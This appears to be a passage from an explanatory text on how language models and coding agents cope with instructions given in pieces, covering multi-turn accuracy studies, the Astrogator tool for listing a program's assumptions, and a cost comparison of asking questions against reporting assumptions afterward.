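When instructions came in pieces, the models' best attempts got only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to write a complete answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and kept relying on it after the user supplied different information. GPT-4o's average on four kinds of task fell from 93.0% with the full instruction to 59.1% when it came in pieces, and restating all the requirements at the end raised it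 to 76.6%.

Newer models have improved somewhat. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on GPT-5 and later models and found a drop of 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models tested did worse when given instructions gradually, and the loss on code varied greatly by model.

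*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the 2025 study didn't test an agent that edits files and runs commands. Such an agent might recover more easily, because a compiler or a failed test can reveal a mistake. It might also have more to undo, because its early guess would be spread over several files. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) found that coding agents also did worse over several turns. In the 287 failed runs it examined, forgotten requirements made up about a third of the causes it identified, and misinterpretations or bad assumptions made up about 14%. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) attributed 87% to 90% of failed rounds to missed requirements, but it used different categories, so the figures aren't comparable.

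A model can still ask questions, since much of the trouble comes from writing the program before the user has answered. An agent can put its important questions in one message, wait for the reply, and then work from a single updated description. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a description that lists the settled requirements and keeps unresolved questions visible. It warns against a summary that "silently turns ambiguity into authority". For example, if the user says "ten or so words", the summary shouldn't say "exactly ten".

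### Choosing first and listing the assumptions

A model can also finish the program and then report how it filled the gaps. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, worked out a way to compute such a report from the program itself. Their tool, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers. The user first approves a query, *s*, in a restricted language that reads much like English. If ⟦*s*⟧ is the set of programs that satisfy the query and *W* is the set the user would accept, the researchers expect that

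*W* ⊆ ⟦*s*⟧

because a query leaves some of the user's wishes out. For a program *p* that satisfies the query, Astrogator therefore also computes *p* ∖ *s*, a high-level description of what the program assumes or does beyond the query.

Suppose the user wants to download a project with the version-control program Git. Some model-written Ansible programs install Git first, which requires administrator rights that the user may not want to grant. Others assume that Git is already installed, and fail if it isn't. A line in the model's report, such as "assumes Git is installed", would let the user decide without reading the code.

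The researchers also asked six models for a program to "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b". They meant both paths to be on the remote machine, but all six programs copied the file from the controlling computer to the remote one. Comparing the programs' behaviour would not have revealed the misreading, because they all did the same thing. Astrogator's query names the machine for each path, so the user can spot a wrong reading before accepting any code.

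On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and caught 92% of the incorrect ones. However, the evaluation accepted any program that satisfied the query. Nobody showed the lists of assumptions to users, so it's untested whether people would read them and notice a choice they didn't want.

That matters a great deal for the word counter. Suppose the model stops at ten words and adds the note "Prints exactly ten words, even if others tie for tenth place." Reading the note takes 0.1 minutes, and a requester who wants the other rule can get it changed in 2 minutes. With the earlier numbers, the expected cost is 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5 minutes if everyone reads the note. Asking first costs 2 minutes, one for the question and one for the useless replies, and a silent guess costs 4. But if only half of the requesters read the note, the rest discover a wrong choice the slow way, and the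 expected cost rises to

0.1 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20) = 2.3 minutes

which is slightly worse than asking. On these numbers, a note is better only if about six in ten people read it.

People are less likely to read a long list of assumptions. Most need a note about ties and capital letters but not a line about the hash table. A maintainer might want the line about the hash table instead, since they can see how the program handles ties and capital letters from its output but would have to search the code for the memory policy.

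The model's report may also leave out the choice that matters. None of the three chatbots that translated the C function `increment` mentioned what happens on overflow, perhaps because they hadn't identified it as a choice. A report computed from the code doesn't depend on whether the model identified a choice. Councilman and colleagues think their full method suits specialised languages best, but even a simple script could list the libraries a C program includes and where it calls `malloc`.

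Reporting assumptions afterward works only if the user can still change the result easily. A word counter with the wrong tie rule is easy to fix, but an Ansible program may already have overwritten a file by the time anyone reads the assumptions behind it. In that case the agent should show its assumptions before running the program, which amounts to asking a question.
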